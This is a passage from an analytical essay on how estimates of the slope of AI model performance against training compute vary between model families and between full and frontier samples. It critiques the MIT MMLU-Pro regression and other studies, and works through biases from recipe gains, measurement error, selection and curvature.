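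The lines were straight, but their slopes differed by more than a factor of four. For each tenfold increase in compute, the main score rose by 0.13 in Meta's OPT family, 0.17 in Pythia, 0.38 in Llama, 0.52 in Llama 2 and 0.58 in CodeLlama. Some of this difference probably comes from the scoring scale. The score is a weighted average of ordinary benchmark results, and weak families such as OPT were close to the floor on several tests.

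Ruan and colleagues gave each of these families its own slope and constant for turning compute into capability. All families share the next step, an S-shaped curve from capability to performance on a harder task. This lets the method include closed models with no compute figure, and the method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. An analyst can also use the method to express any model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Because the slopes can differ between families, the method's success is not evidence for a universal scaling exponent.

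Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise this approach for needing a separate coefficient for each pair of family and benchmark, which they say leads to poor predictions. They give each family its own constants for a few underlying skills, but assume that model size and training data have the same effects in every family. They model these constants as random effects, that is, as draws from a normal distribution.

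Random effects need less data than fixed effects, but they usually assume that a family's recipe is unrelated to its models' size and training data. If newer families have both better recipes and more compute, part of the omitted-variable bias returns. Adding each family's average log compute to a simple linear regression removes this bias, because the slope on a model's own compute then comes from differences within families, as it does with fixed effects.

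A random slope relaxes the other assumption, that every family gains equally from scale. Each family's slope is the overall average plus its own deviation, and estimates for families with little data are pulled towards the average. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, uses random constants and slopes in a regression of log-odds on log parameter count. It warns that without them, related results would be treated as independent and the intervals would be too narrow.

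In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used random slopes to test whether an average slope is meaningful. They analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks, with the base-10 log of parameter count as the main predictor. They let the slope vary by architecture, benchmark, contributor, type of post-training, and combinations of these.

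Hardy and colleagues divided the square of the average slope by the total variance of the slopes around it and got 1.12, so the standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of their average. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative, meaning that larger models do worse. The researchers conclude that a single average slope would be misleading.

Benchmarks were the largest single source of variation in slopes, accounting for 30%, and floors and ceilings in the raw scores probably explain some of that. Contributors accounted for 17%, architectures for 13% and post-training for 3%, with combinations making up the rest. When Hardy and colleagues instead estimated a general ability underlying all six benchmarks, its slope was very stable, with a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the slope of the raw scores. They caution that the two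 figures are not directly interchangeable, because they cover different sources of variation.

These results are for parameter count, which is equivalent to compute only among models trained on the same number of tokens. They still support using a broad capability score, rather than one benchmark, to estimate a single slope for many kinds of model.

### Open families as a guide to frontier models

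Frontier developers rarely release several sizes of a model with a compute figure for each, so open families are often the only source for a fixed-recipe exponent. That exponent varies between families. The capability slopes that Ho and colleagues found within families convert to time-horizon exponents of about 0.44 for Llama 3.1, 0.55 for Qwen 2.5, 0.66 for Llama and 0.74 for Llama 2, all on raw compute. Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the two families with the lowest exponents. A study of the first two Llama generations might have reported an exponent about 40% higher using the same method.

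The conversion is rough, and it puts both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 below the range of 0.64 to 0.76 implied by the adjusted exponent, so the two methods give different results even for the same families. Researchers also disagree about whether Qwen 2.5 is suitable. Whitfill and colleagues considered its distillation minimal, but Ho and colleagues excluded the family because of it.

GPT-4.5's estimated training compute is about 100 times that of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in either family. Extending the line that far assumes a constant exponent, and the flattening at the top is a reason to doubt that assumption. Both families also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so a frontier model's extra compute may now go into a kind of training that these families barely include and whose return their slopes don't measure.

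The two families are decent evidence that horizons rise smoothly with compute when the recipe stays the same, but much weaker evidence for the value of 0.454 at the frontier. An analyst who has to use such an estimate should report each family's slope separately, on both raw and adjusted compute, and repeat the fit without the smallest models, which are furthest from the frontier and most likely to have benefited from distillation.

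## How the estimate changes between full and frontier samples

Open model families may be a poor guide to the largest models. An analyst can instead take released models from many developers and fit the line only to the leading ones. This can change the slope by a factor of two or more, but published estimates differ on whether it becomes steeper or shallower.

### What counts as the frontier

Analysts use "frontier sample" for at least four kinds of subsample.

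| Definition | Example | What it selects on |
|---|---|---|
| Most compute | The ten largest training runs at each date, or every model above 10^23 FLOP | Compute |
| Highest score | The ten best models on a benchmark | Performance |
| Record at release | Models that beat every earlier model | Performance relative to date |
| Top slice at each compute level | The best 2% of models with similar compute | Performance relative to compute |

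GPT-4.5 belongs to some of these samples but not others. With an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, it is a frontier model by compute. It also has the highest MMLU-Pro score in Mertens and colleagues' data, which excludes reasoning models. Ho and colleagues included reasoning models, and on their capability scale GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below the 2.28 of OpenAI's earlier o1, so it did not set a record at release. It probably isn't among the top-scoring models for its compute either, because it scores lower than Mertens and colleagues' regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date.

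A fixed compute threshold becomes less selective every year. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by 2024 standards, was trained with about seven times the table's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Ranking models by compute at release avoids this problem.

Samples of record-setting models are small, and their composition can change abruptly. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A slope fitted through these records would include part of the gain from reasoning.

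In laboratory work, "frontier" usually means the best run at each compute level. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their loss curves to this compute-optimal frontier and found that a modern transformer's reducible loss fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.093. They controlled the recipe, so the best run at each level was the one with the best balance of parameters and data. Among released models, the best at each level may also have a better recipe, more post-training or a lucky score.

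If the true relationship is a straight line, selecting on compute leaves the slope unbiased, whereas selecting on score usually flattens it.

### The MIT regression

The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues has the most detailed comparison. Most of the 809 models they analyzed come from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. They added closed models and some of the largest open ones from a leaderboard run by TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. Model developers reported some of the TIGER Lab leaderboard's scores themselves.

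Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log10 C + period effect + developer effect + e

where y is the MMLU-Pro score after correcting for guessing, C is training compute and e is whatever is left over for each model. The slope β is in natural log-odds per tenfold increase in compute.

The three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Ten major developers each have their own constant. The other developers are grouped by whether their models are small, medium or large on average, and each group shares one constant. The researchers clustered the standard errors by developer to allow for correlated errors among models from the same company.

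Seven of the ten major developers qualified by having more than three models in the data and at least one score above 30%. The researchers added OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because these companies had released well-known, high-performing models. Performance therefore partly determined which developers were included, though the sample includes each company's weak models along with its strong ones.

Mertens and colleagues also split the 122 models from major developers at their median compute and ran the regression on each half.

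| Sample | Models | Slope (standard error) | Odds after 10× compute | Compute needed to go from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | × 2.2 | 25× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | × 2.4 | 17× |
| Major developers, below median compute | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | × 3.0 | 10× |
| Major developers, above median compute | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | × 1.6 | 225× |

The last two columns convert the slopes into more familiar units. Raising a score from 50% to 75% triples the odds of a right answer. This takes 10 times the compute at the lower half's slope and 225 times at the upper half's slope.

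The upper half is only a rough frontier sample. It contains every model from a major developer above a cut-off that stays fixed for the whole two and a half years, and most of those models were neither the largest nor the best of their time. A stricter definition would have left very few models for estimating the regression's 13 coefficients.

Restricting the sample to major developers raises the slope slightly, and restricting it further to their larger models nearly halves it. The full-sample slope mostly reflects models from other organisations, which account for 687 of the 809. Many of these are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models.

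The slopes of the two halves differ by 0.629. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.240² + 0.116²) = 0.267, and the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

The two slope estimates aren't quite independent, because some developers have models in both halves. Errors shared within a company could push the slopes in the same or opposite directions, so the correct standard error of the gap could be smaller or larger than 0.267. The lower half also covers only seven developers, too few for clustered standard errors to be reliable. A single regression on all 122 models, with every coefficient allowed to differ between the halves, would estimate the gap and its standard error directly. The gap is still fairly good evidence that the slope is lower among the larger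 models in this dataset.

### Algorithmic progress in each sample

Mertens and colleagues convert a period effect into an equivalent amount of compute with the formula

compute multiplier = 10^(period effect/β)

In the full sample, models from the last period have log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first, after adjusting for compute and developer. Dividing by 0.789, the rise in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, gives 0.877 powers of ten, equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This is the study's headline figure for shared algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that benefited developers in general. The same formula gives very different results for the other columns of the study's regression table.

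| Sample | Period effect (standard error) | Slope | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.692 (0.128) | 0.789 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 0.307 (0.230) | 0.885 | 2.2× |
| Below median compute | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.096 | 1.7× |
| Above median compute | 0.799 (0.271) | 0.467 | 51× |

The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed for a given score fell about 3.5-fold per year in the full sample, 1.4-fold in the lower half and 11-fold in the upper half.

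Most of the difference between the multipliers of 7.5 and 51 comes from the slope. The upper half's period effect is only slightly larger than the full sample's, and dividing it by the full-sample slope would give a multiplier of about 10.

Both estimates are imprecise. Even with the slopes held fixed, the range within two standard errors of the period effect runs from a 3.5-fold to about a 740-fold efficiency gain in the upper half, and from a fourfold loss to a 12-fold gain in the lower half. The ranges overlap, so these data don't establish that algorithms improved faster for large models.

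The developer effects are even less stable. In the lower half, Nvidia's models have log-odds 2.16 higher than Meta's at the same compute and period, which converts to a 94-fold efficiency advantage. In the upper half, Meta's log-odds are 2.03 higher, which converts to an advantage of about 22,000-fold because the difference is divided by a smaller slope. That figure is implausible, and probably comes from one or a few unusually weak Nvidia models, with the gap magnified by the low slope. Analysts who report such multipliers should also give the underlying log-odds.

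### The claim that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance

According to the study's abstract, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary by the research group behind the study, describes this share as "explained by scale alone".

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much of the variation between models is explained by compute. This method adds the explanatory factors to the regression in every possible order and averages each one's contribution to R². Compute accounted for 32% of the variation among all models and 45% among those of major developers. The earlier percentage is not a share of the variation between frontier models.

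The 80–90% figure comes from splitting the predicted log-odds of individual models into parts for compute, period, developer and the model's own residual. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last.

These shares depend on the baseline from which compute is measured, because a log scale has no natural zero. The published percentages match the regression coefficients if the baseline is about 10^18 FLOP. GPT-4.5 is then 9.6 orders of magnitude above it, and compute contributes 0.789 × 9.6 = 7.6 log-odds out of a total of 8.6. With a baseline of 10^24 FLOP, compute's share for the same model would be about 73%.

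Comparing the two models directly avoids having to choose a baseline. GPT-4.5's log-odds are 2.5 higher than Llama 2 70B's. The table splits this gain first using the full-sample coefficients, as the study does, and then using those from the upper half.

| Part of the gain in log-odds | Full-sample coefficients | Upper-half coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
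| Developer | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model-specific residual | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

With the full-sample slope, compute accounts for more than the whole gain, and a large negative residual for GPT-4.5 offsets the excess. With the upper-half slope, compute accounts for about 68% of the gain. Varying that slope by two standard errors in either direction gives a share between 34% and 102%.

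The conclusion that compute is the largest contributor holds in both samples. The claim that other factors had only a modest role is less well supported, because in the right-hand column shared progress and the difference between developers together contribute nearly as much as compute.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, using 785 models. Compute's share for the top model fell slightly over time, from 75% to 73%, so its rise from 77% to 88% on MMLU-Pro is not a general feature of frontier progress. Shared algorithmic progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

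### Changes over time and guessed compute figures

The main regression assumes the same slope in every period. To test this assumption, Mertens and colleagues added interactions between period and log compute, again using all 809 models. The slope was 0.642 in the first period, with a standard error of 0.252. It was 0.128 higher in the second and 0.160 higher in the third, but these differences had standard errors of 0.169 and 0.193, so neither difference was statistically significant.

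The range within two standard errors of the estimated later change is −0.23 to 0.55. If the first-period slope is held at its estimate, the final slope could be between 0.42 and 1.19, so the test can't rule out a substantial change. But the estimated slope rose over time, which is evidence against the idea that the upper half's slope is low because all recent models gain less from compute.

It also can't show whether the slope depends on scale, because every period pools small models with large ones. To test that directly, the regression could include the square of log compute or an interaction between log compute and membership in the upper half.

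Another check removed the 16 models whose compute figures were guesses from LifeArchitect.ai. The top model in the last period is then DeepSeek V3, and the study attributes 1.5 log-odds of its gain over Llama 2 70B to compute. The two models' listed compute differs by 1.9 powers of ten, which implies a slope of about 0.79. The guessed figures therefore have little effect on the full-sample slope, as expected for 2% of the data.

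They could matter much more for the upper half, where they might make up as many as 16 of the 61 models. The published rerun covers only the pooled sample of 793 models, so it doesn't show whether they do.

The rerun is also weaker support for the claim about frontier performance than it appears. The study's table gives the gain from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 as 2.5 log-odds, but that is the figure for GPT-4.5, and the two scores imply 1.8. Compute's contribution of 1.5 would still be about four-fifths of this. However, the listed compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is about 18 times too high, and correcting it leaves only about four times Llama 2 70B's compute. At a slope of 0.79, compute then contributes about 0.5 log-odds, roughly a quarter of the gain. (Correcting the figures for other mixture-of-experts models might change the slope too.)

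The conclusion that compute drives most frontier progress depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute nobody outside OpenAI knows. If its true compute were a tenth of the estimate, compute would account for half of the gain under the upper-half slope.

### A published pair that goes the other way

The appendix to *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* also reports estimates for a full sample and a frontier sample. It regresses the natural log of a model's benchmark score on the natural log of training compute, so the slopes are scaling exponents for accuracy.

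The full sample has 131 models from 2020 to 2025. The frontier sample has 56 models from 2024 and 2025, each with at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute and results on at least two benchmarks. The standard errors, in brackets, are robust to uneven scatter.

| Outcome | Full sample (131 models) | Frontier sample (56 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score across benchmarks | 0.064 (0.021) | 0.159 (0.030) |
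| Best score on any benchmark | 0.095 (0.017) | 0.182 (0.024) |

For the average score, the frontier exponent is 2.5 times the full-sample exponent. Ten times the compute raises accuracy by 16% in relative terms with the full-sample exponent and by 44% with the frontier exponent. Doubling the score would take about 50,000 times the compute with the full-sample exponent and 78 times with the frontier exponent.

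The fit to log accuracy doesn't cap scores at 100%, so the frontier exponent can't hold for long. At that exponent, a hundred times the compute would raise the frontier sample's average score from 66.7% to 139%.

These exponents are on a different scale from the MIT slopes, but they can be roughly converted. Near a score p, a slope in log accuracy equals the slope in log-odds multiplied by (1 − p). At the average score of each sample, the exponents correspond to about 0.31 natural log-odds per tenfold increase in compute in the full sample and 1.10 in the frontier sample. The MIT study's slopes are 0.789 for all models and 0.467 for the larger ones from major developers. The difference in scale therefore does not explain why the two sets of estimates change in opposite directions.

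The appendix attributes the higher frontier exponent mainly to better architectures, training methods and data, though it also mentions selection. The MIT interaction test gives little support for such a large improvement over time. Its estimated slope rose by a quarter between the first and last periods, and even an increase two standard errors larger would not have doubled the slope.

The difference more likely comes from the design of the samples. The frontier sample differs from the full one in release dates, minimum compute and number of benchmarks, so nobody can tell which of these raised the exponent. The frontier sample also isn't very selective, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised in programming, ranks fifth in it by average score.

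Averaging each model's available scores can also distort the estimate, because models are tested on different benchmarks. These range from MATH Level 5 to FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with much lower scores. A strong model tested on both can have a lower average than a weaker model tested only on the easier one. If evaluators mostly run the hardest tests on the largest models, the full-sample exponent will be too low. The capability score avoids this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty. Using each model's best score instead of its average would favor models tested on more benchmarks, because they have more chances of a high score.

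The regression also includes reasoning models without adjusting for how long they reason. DeepSeek-R1, which was built from DeepSeek V3, averages 81%, while an updated version of V3 averages 72%. The two models used nearly the same amount of pretraining compute, so it can explain little of the gap.

Adding year effects to the full-sample regression lowered its exponent only from 0.064 to 0.058. The frontier regression has no year effects, so its exponent includes any improvement in training recipes between early 2024 and late 2025 that correlated with compute.

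The appendix reports that the frontier exponent is stable across narrower samples. It was 0.163 for the 34 models with at least three benchmarks, 0.171 for the 23 models from 2025, and 0.147 with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. But at least one reported figure must be wrong, because the summary statistics list the smallest frontier model at 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, so raising the threshold to 10^24 would have removed no models and left the exponent unchanged.

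The growth model uses a baseline of 0.064 in one place and 0.08 in another. The choice hardly affects its growth forecast for 2050, but it would greatly affect forecasts of benchmark scores that used the same exponent. Given the problems with the data, the MIT slopes are better evidence, and the appendix is mainly useful for showing that a frontier sample can raise the estimate as well as lower it.

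Ho and colleagues report slopes of 0.22 and 0.168, but the lower one comes from three Llama families rather than a frontier sample, so the pair does not show how the estimate changes between full and frontier samples.

### Fitting a high quantile

Choosing the frontier by score at each compute level keeps small models in the sample, so the sample still covers a wide range of compute. The simplest version fits a curve through the best score at each level. Zhang and colleagues argue against this and instead fit the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with similar compute exceed.

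Comparing maxima can bias the slope because the maximum tends to rise with the number of models. Among the main developers in the MIT data, the scatter around the regression is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds, if it is roughly normal. The best of 200 such models will on average be 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten will be only 1.54 above it. If there are 200 models at one compute level and ten at a level ten times higher, a line through the two maxima will be too shallow by about 0.6 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. That would remove most of the full-sample slope of 0.789.

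A single outlier can also determine the maximum. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish why, but they note that isolated results like this can come from tuning a model to the benchmark or from leaked questions.

Their curve for each benchmark is

q(z) = y0 + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 log of the base model's pretraining compute, σ is the sigmoid, y0 is a floor and y0 + L is a ceiling. The floor and ceiling are estimated along with a and β. This is an S-shape in raw accuracy, so β is not directly comparable with the MIT slopes unless the floor is zero and the ceiling is 100%.

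Ordinary regression would put this curve through the middle of the data. To put it near the top, they used the pinball loss, which treats errors above and below the curve differently:

loss = 0.98 × (y − q) if the score y is above the curve
loss = 0.02 × (q − y) if it is below

The fit penalises a model one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model one point below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above it. The researchers used a slightly smoothed version of this penalty, which is easier to minimise.

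The fitted curves estimate the attainable score, which is the score that the best post-training methods reach with a given amount of pretraining. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. The slope of each curve describes how the leading recipes' results change with scale. It equals the return from scaling a fixed recipe only if the leading recipes are equally far ahead of the rest at every level of compute.

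The 98th percentile estimate is also less reliable for large models. Up to June 2024, the leaderboard data had 167 models based on Llama 3 8B but only 26 based on Llama 3 70B. Two per cent of 26 is about half a model, so the 98th percentile is hard to distinguish from the maximum near the top of the compute range. The curve there depends partly on the assumed S-shape and on models at neighbouring compute levels.

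### Stability over time, and the exception of mathematics

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against models from the next period, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. Because each curve uses models from a limited period, improvements in recipes are less likely to inflate its slope.

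On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a curve would meet that standard even if 4% of models exceeded it, twice the intended share, or if it was so far too high that none did.

The pinball loss is a better test because it also penalises a curve for being too high. The S-shaped curve's average loss on later models was 0.0049 across all six benchmarks, compared with 0.0062 for a constant that ignored compute. A more flexible curve did no better. These results support using a simple curve for predictions one period ahead, within the range of compute already observed.

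The researchers then tested about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best new results still fell below the old curves. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where newer models scored above the old curve.

In a separate regression on model size, the limit rose much faster in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated 98th percentile score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases probably comes from compute, since newer models of a given size tend to train on more tokens.

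The slope of the 98th percentile with respect to model size also rose, from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro, measured in log-odds per unit of log parameter count. (The paper does not state the base of this log.) The near-zero slope on MMLU-Pro is hard to take literally because scale strongly predicts performance on that benchmark in the MIT data.

Post-training is probably one reason mathematics behaves differently. On MMLU-Pro, official base models without instruction tuning score close to the 98th-percentile curve. On MATH Level 5, they score far below that benchmark's curve, which leaves more room for better post-training to raise scores without extra pretraining compute.

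The improvement in mathematics was also uneven. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the new models against pretraining compute, the limit on MATH Level 5 had risen mostly at high compute and changed little at low compute. A forecast based on the early 2025 curve would have been roughly right for the low-compute models that followed and too low for the high-compute ones.

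## Why the sample changes the slope

A frontier sample can have a different slope from the full sample even if compute has the same effect on every model. Improvements in training recipes, errors in the compute figures and the rule for choosing models can all create a gap. The gap can also reflect a real change in returns to compute with scale. Some of these causes make the frontier slope steeper and others make it flatter, so they can partly cancel, and we can't infer the cause of the gap from its size.

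### Improving recipes

Leaving release date out of the regression inflates the slope by the yearly recipe gain times d, where d is how many years later models are released, on average, for each natural-log unit increase in compute. A frontier sample usually has a larger d than a full sample, because frontier models follow the compute trend closely, while a full sample includes small models from every year.

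As an illustration, take the fixed-recipe slope of 0.168 capability units per natural-log unit of compute and the recipe gain of 0.297 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated using the Llama families. Let frontier compute grow 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Epoch AI recommends, which is 1.50 natural-log units. If every frontier model lies exactly on this trend, d is 1/1.50 years and

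frontier slope = 0.168 + 0.297/1.50 = 0.37

For the full sample, suppose release dates have a standard deviation of one year. Models released at the same time differ in compute, with a standard deviation of 2 natural-log units (a factor of 7.4). With the same growth in average compute,

d = 1.50/(1.50² + 2²) = 0.24 years

full-sample slope = 0.168 + 0.297 × 0.24 = 0.24

The slope is about 50% steeper in the frontier sample than in the full sample, although the true return to compute is 0.168 in both. Ten times the compute appears to add 0.84 capability units in the frontier sample and 0.55 in the full sample, but the true gain is 0.39.

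The frontier slope is nearly the same whichever Llama family supplies the inputs. It is 0.39 with Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 and recipe gain of 0.40, and 0.37 with Llama 2's slope of 0.20 and recipe gain of 0.26. The full-sample slope varies more, from 0.22 with the Llama 3.1 inputs to 0.26 with the Llama 2 inputs. The frontier slope is therefore 1.8 times as steep as the full-sample slope with Llama 3.1 and 1.4 times as steep with Llama 2.

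The frontier bias is larger when compute grows more slowly, because recipes improve more in the time compute takes to grow by a given factor. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but that growth among the ten largest models slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020. With the same recipe gain, a frontier growing 9.5-fold a year would have a slope of 0.30, and one growing fivefold would have a slope of 0.35. If growth slowed to a doubling each year and recipes kept improving at the same pace, the slope would reach 0.60, which an analyst could easily mistake for a rise in the value of compute.

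One can check for this bias by regressing release date on log compute in each sample, which gives a value of d for each. The difference between the two values, multiplied by a plausible recipe gain, predicts how much steeper the frontier slope should be. If recipe gains caused the gap between the slopes, adding a date control to both regressions of performance on compute should shrink it by roughly the predicted amount. This second check fails when frontier compute follows release date almost exactly.

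### Random errors in the compute figures

Random errors move models left or right on the graph without changing their performance, which flattens the fitted line. *Regression dilution bias*, a guide to correcting such errors in medical research, gives the share of the slope that survives as the reliability ratio:

estimated slope = true slope × var(true)/(var(true) + var(error))

Here var(true) is the variance of the models' true log compute, and var(error) is the variance of the errors. The same error therefore distorts the slope more in a sample with a narrow range of compute. The table gives both the errors and the spread of true compute as standard deviations in decades, where one decade is a factor of ten. In the last two columns, release date accounts for 64% of the variance in true compute, and controlling for date removes that part.

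| Typical error | Spread 1.0 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 1.0, with date control | Spread 0.4, with date control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 decades | 92% | 64% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.6 decades | 74% | 31% | 50% | 14% |
| 0.9 decades | 55% | 16% | 31% | 7% |

The three error sizes correspond to Epoch AI's confidence grades. A spread of 1.0 is realistic for a large full sample. In the data Mertens and colleagues assembled, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 decades if log compute is roughly normal.

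How much more the slope shrinks in a narrow sample depends on how the analyst chose the models. The 64% figure applies if the choice had nothing to do with the errors, for example if the analyst took each leading developer's main model. If the analyst instead took every model in a wide sample above a threshold of *recorded* compute, some models pass only because their figures are too high, so the errors are no longer independent of true compute. If true compute and the errors are both normally distributed, the estimated slope above the threshold is still 92% of the true slope, as in the wide sample. The slope shrinks further in a frontier sample chosen this way only if its compute figures are less accurate, as they usually are for closed models.

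Some errors don't flatten the line. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon exposure in which people without their own measurement were assigned the average for their area. If such averages are correct and individuals vary around them equally in every area, the slope in a simple regression stays unbiased. An analyst who gives an undisclosed model the average log compute of similar models makes this kind of error, as long as the average is right for that group. The 18-fold overcount for DeepSeek V3, by contrast, is a one-sided error. It moves a high-scoring model far to the right, which flattens the top of the graph.

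When the regression controls for date, errors in compute also affect the date coefficient. *Accounting for measurement error to assess the effect of air pollution* warns that random error can bias estimates upward when explanatory variables are correlated. Here, errors that lower the compute slope raise the estimate of algorithmic progress. If errors reduce the slope from 0.168 to 0.12, or 71% of its original value, and compute grows by 1.50 natural-log units a year, the estimated recipe gain rises from 0.297 to 0.297 + 0.048 × 1.50 = 0.37 units a year.

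These figures almost exactly match the two from Ho and colleagues' regression with a linear date term. The match is weak evidence that measurement error was the cause, because anything that lowers the compute slope raises the recipe gain in the same way. But it does show that modest errors could make a sixfold yearly efficiency gain look 20-fold.

Analysts can estimate the reliability ratio by measuring the same quantity twice. *Reflection on modern methods* explains how medical researchers do this with repeated measurements on some participants, then use the ratio to correct the slope. For AI models, the analyst can compare compute estimates based on operation counts with estimates based on hardware and training time. If the two sets of errors are independent and similar in size, the correlation between the estimates in log compute is the reliability ratio. Both estimates usually exist only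 for open models, though, so the ratio will overstate how reliable compute estimates are for closed frontier models.

An easier method is a simulation that adds random errors of 0.3 decades to every compute figure, refits the line, and repeats this several hundred times. If the figures already contain independent errors of that size, the average slope will fall from 92% to 85% of its true value in a sample with a spread of 1.0 decades, and from 64% to 47% in a sample with a spread of 0.4. If the slope falls steeply, the original estimate was probably already too low.

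### Cutting on compute or on score

A small invented dataset shows why the selection rule matters. It has 15 models, three at each of five levels of compute. The true slope is one point of capability for each tenfold increase in compute. At every level, one model is on the trend line, one is a point above it and one is a point below.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Capability of the three models | Models scoring at least 3 |
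|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0, 1, 2 | none |
| 10^23 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 10^25 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 10^26 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

Fitting an ordinary regression to different subsets gives these results:

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold increase in compute | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 15 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Compute of at least 10^24 FLOP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
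| Score of at least 3 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Score of at least 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The compute cut leaves the slope at 1.00 because it removes strong and weak models alike. In real data, the slope would vary around the true value. The cut also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error more than doubles because the sample has fewer models and a narrower range of compute.

The score cut keeps small models only if they did unusually well. The one model kept at 10^23 FLOP is one point above the true line, the two at 10^24 are half a point above it on average, and those at higher compute are on it. This raises the left end of the fitted line. *In models we trust* describes the problem using the economist James Heckman's method, in which a regression on a selected sample needs an additional term for the average error of the selected units. Here that term shrinks as compute rises, so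 leaving it out makes the slope too shallow.

The standard error does not reflect this bias. The two nine-model samples overlap heavily, but the biased one has the smaller standard error because dropping models based on their scores also removes some of the scatter.

Selection on score can also come from missing data. Suppose developers withhold the compute figures for the best model at each of the two highest compute levels, as they often do for leading closed models. The slope fitted to the remaining 13 models is 0.86.

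If a sample includes only models that set records at release, the score needed to enter the sample rises over time. A small model enters only if its recipe is unusually good for its date, which flattens the slope. But record scores also follow release date closely, which steepens the slope if the regression doesn't control for date. The direction of the overall bias depends on the data.

Taking the best model at each level of compute gives a slope of 1.00 in the invented data, because every level has the same number of models and the same scatter. When the number of models varies between levels, a high percentile is safer than the maximum, for the same reasons that Zhang and colleagues chose to fit the 98th percentile.

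One test for selection is to rank the models by compute instead of score, keep the same number, and refit. A much steeper slope suggests that the score cut had flattened the original estimate, although the new sample may also differ in release dates and developers.

### Curvature

If the true relationship is curved, a straight line fitted to large models has a different slope from one fitted to all models, even with perfect data. Floors make the slope for all models shallower than the slope for large models, while ceilings and diminishing returns make it steeper.

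Suppose a model's true log-odds rise by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in compute, but 5% of the test's questions are faulty, so the highest possible score is 95%. The local slope in measured natural log-odds is then 0.76 for a model scoring 48%, but only 0.55 for one scoring 86%. An uncorrected guessing floor instead lowers the slope more for weak models. On a test with ten options per question, a model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 19%, and the local slope there is 0.42. For a model that knows half the answers, the slope is 0.73.

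Diminishing returns can also flatten the line when the scale has no ceiling. In the curved version of their time-horizon regression, Whitfill and colleagues let the scaling exponent vary with compute as

exponent at compute C = β × C^ρ

Their estimate of ρ was negative. For illustration, a value of −0.05 would lower the exponent by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. If one sample were centred at 1,000 times the compute of another, its exponent would then be about 29% lower.

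A graph that pools models from different dates can hide curvature in the relationship between compute and performance. Ho and colleagues' capability scores look roughly linear in log compute, but the largest models are also the newest, and their better training recipes raise their scores. This could offset diminishing returns to compute. It is therefore best to test for curvature with a regression that controls for date and includes the square of log compute (subtracting the sample average before squaring). A negative coefficient on the squared term means that the slope falls as compute increases.

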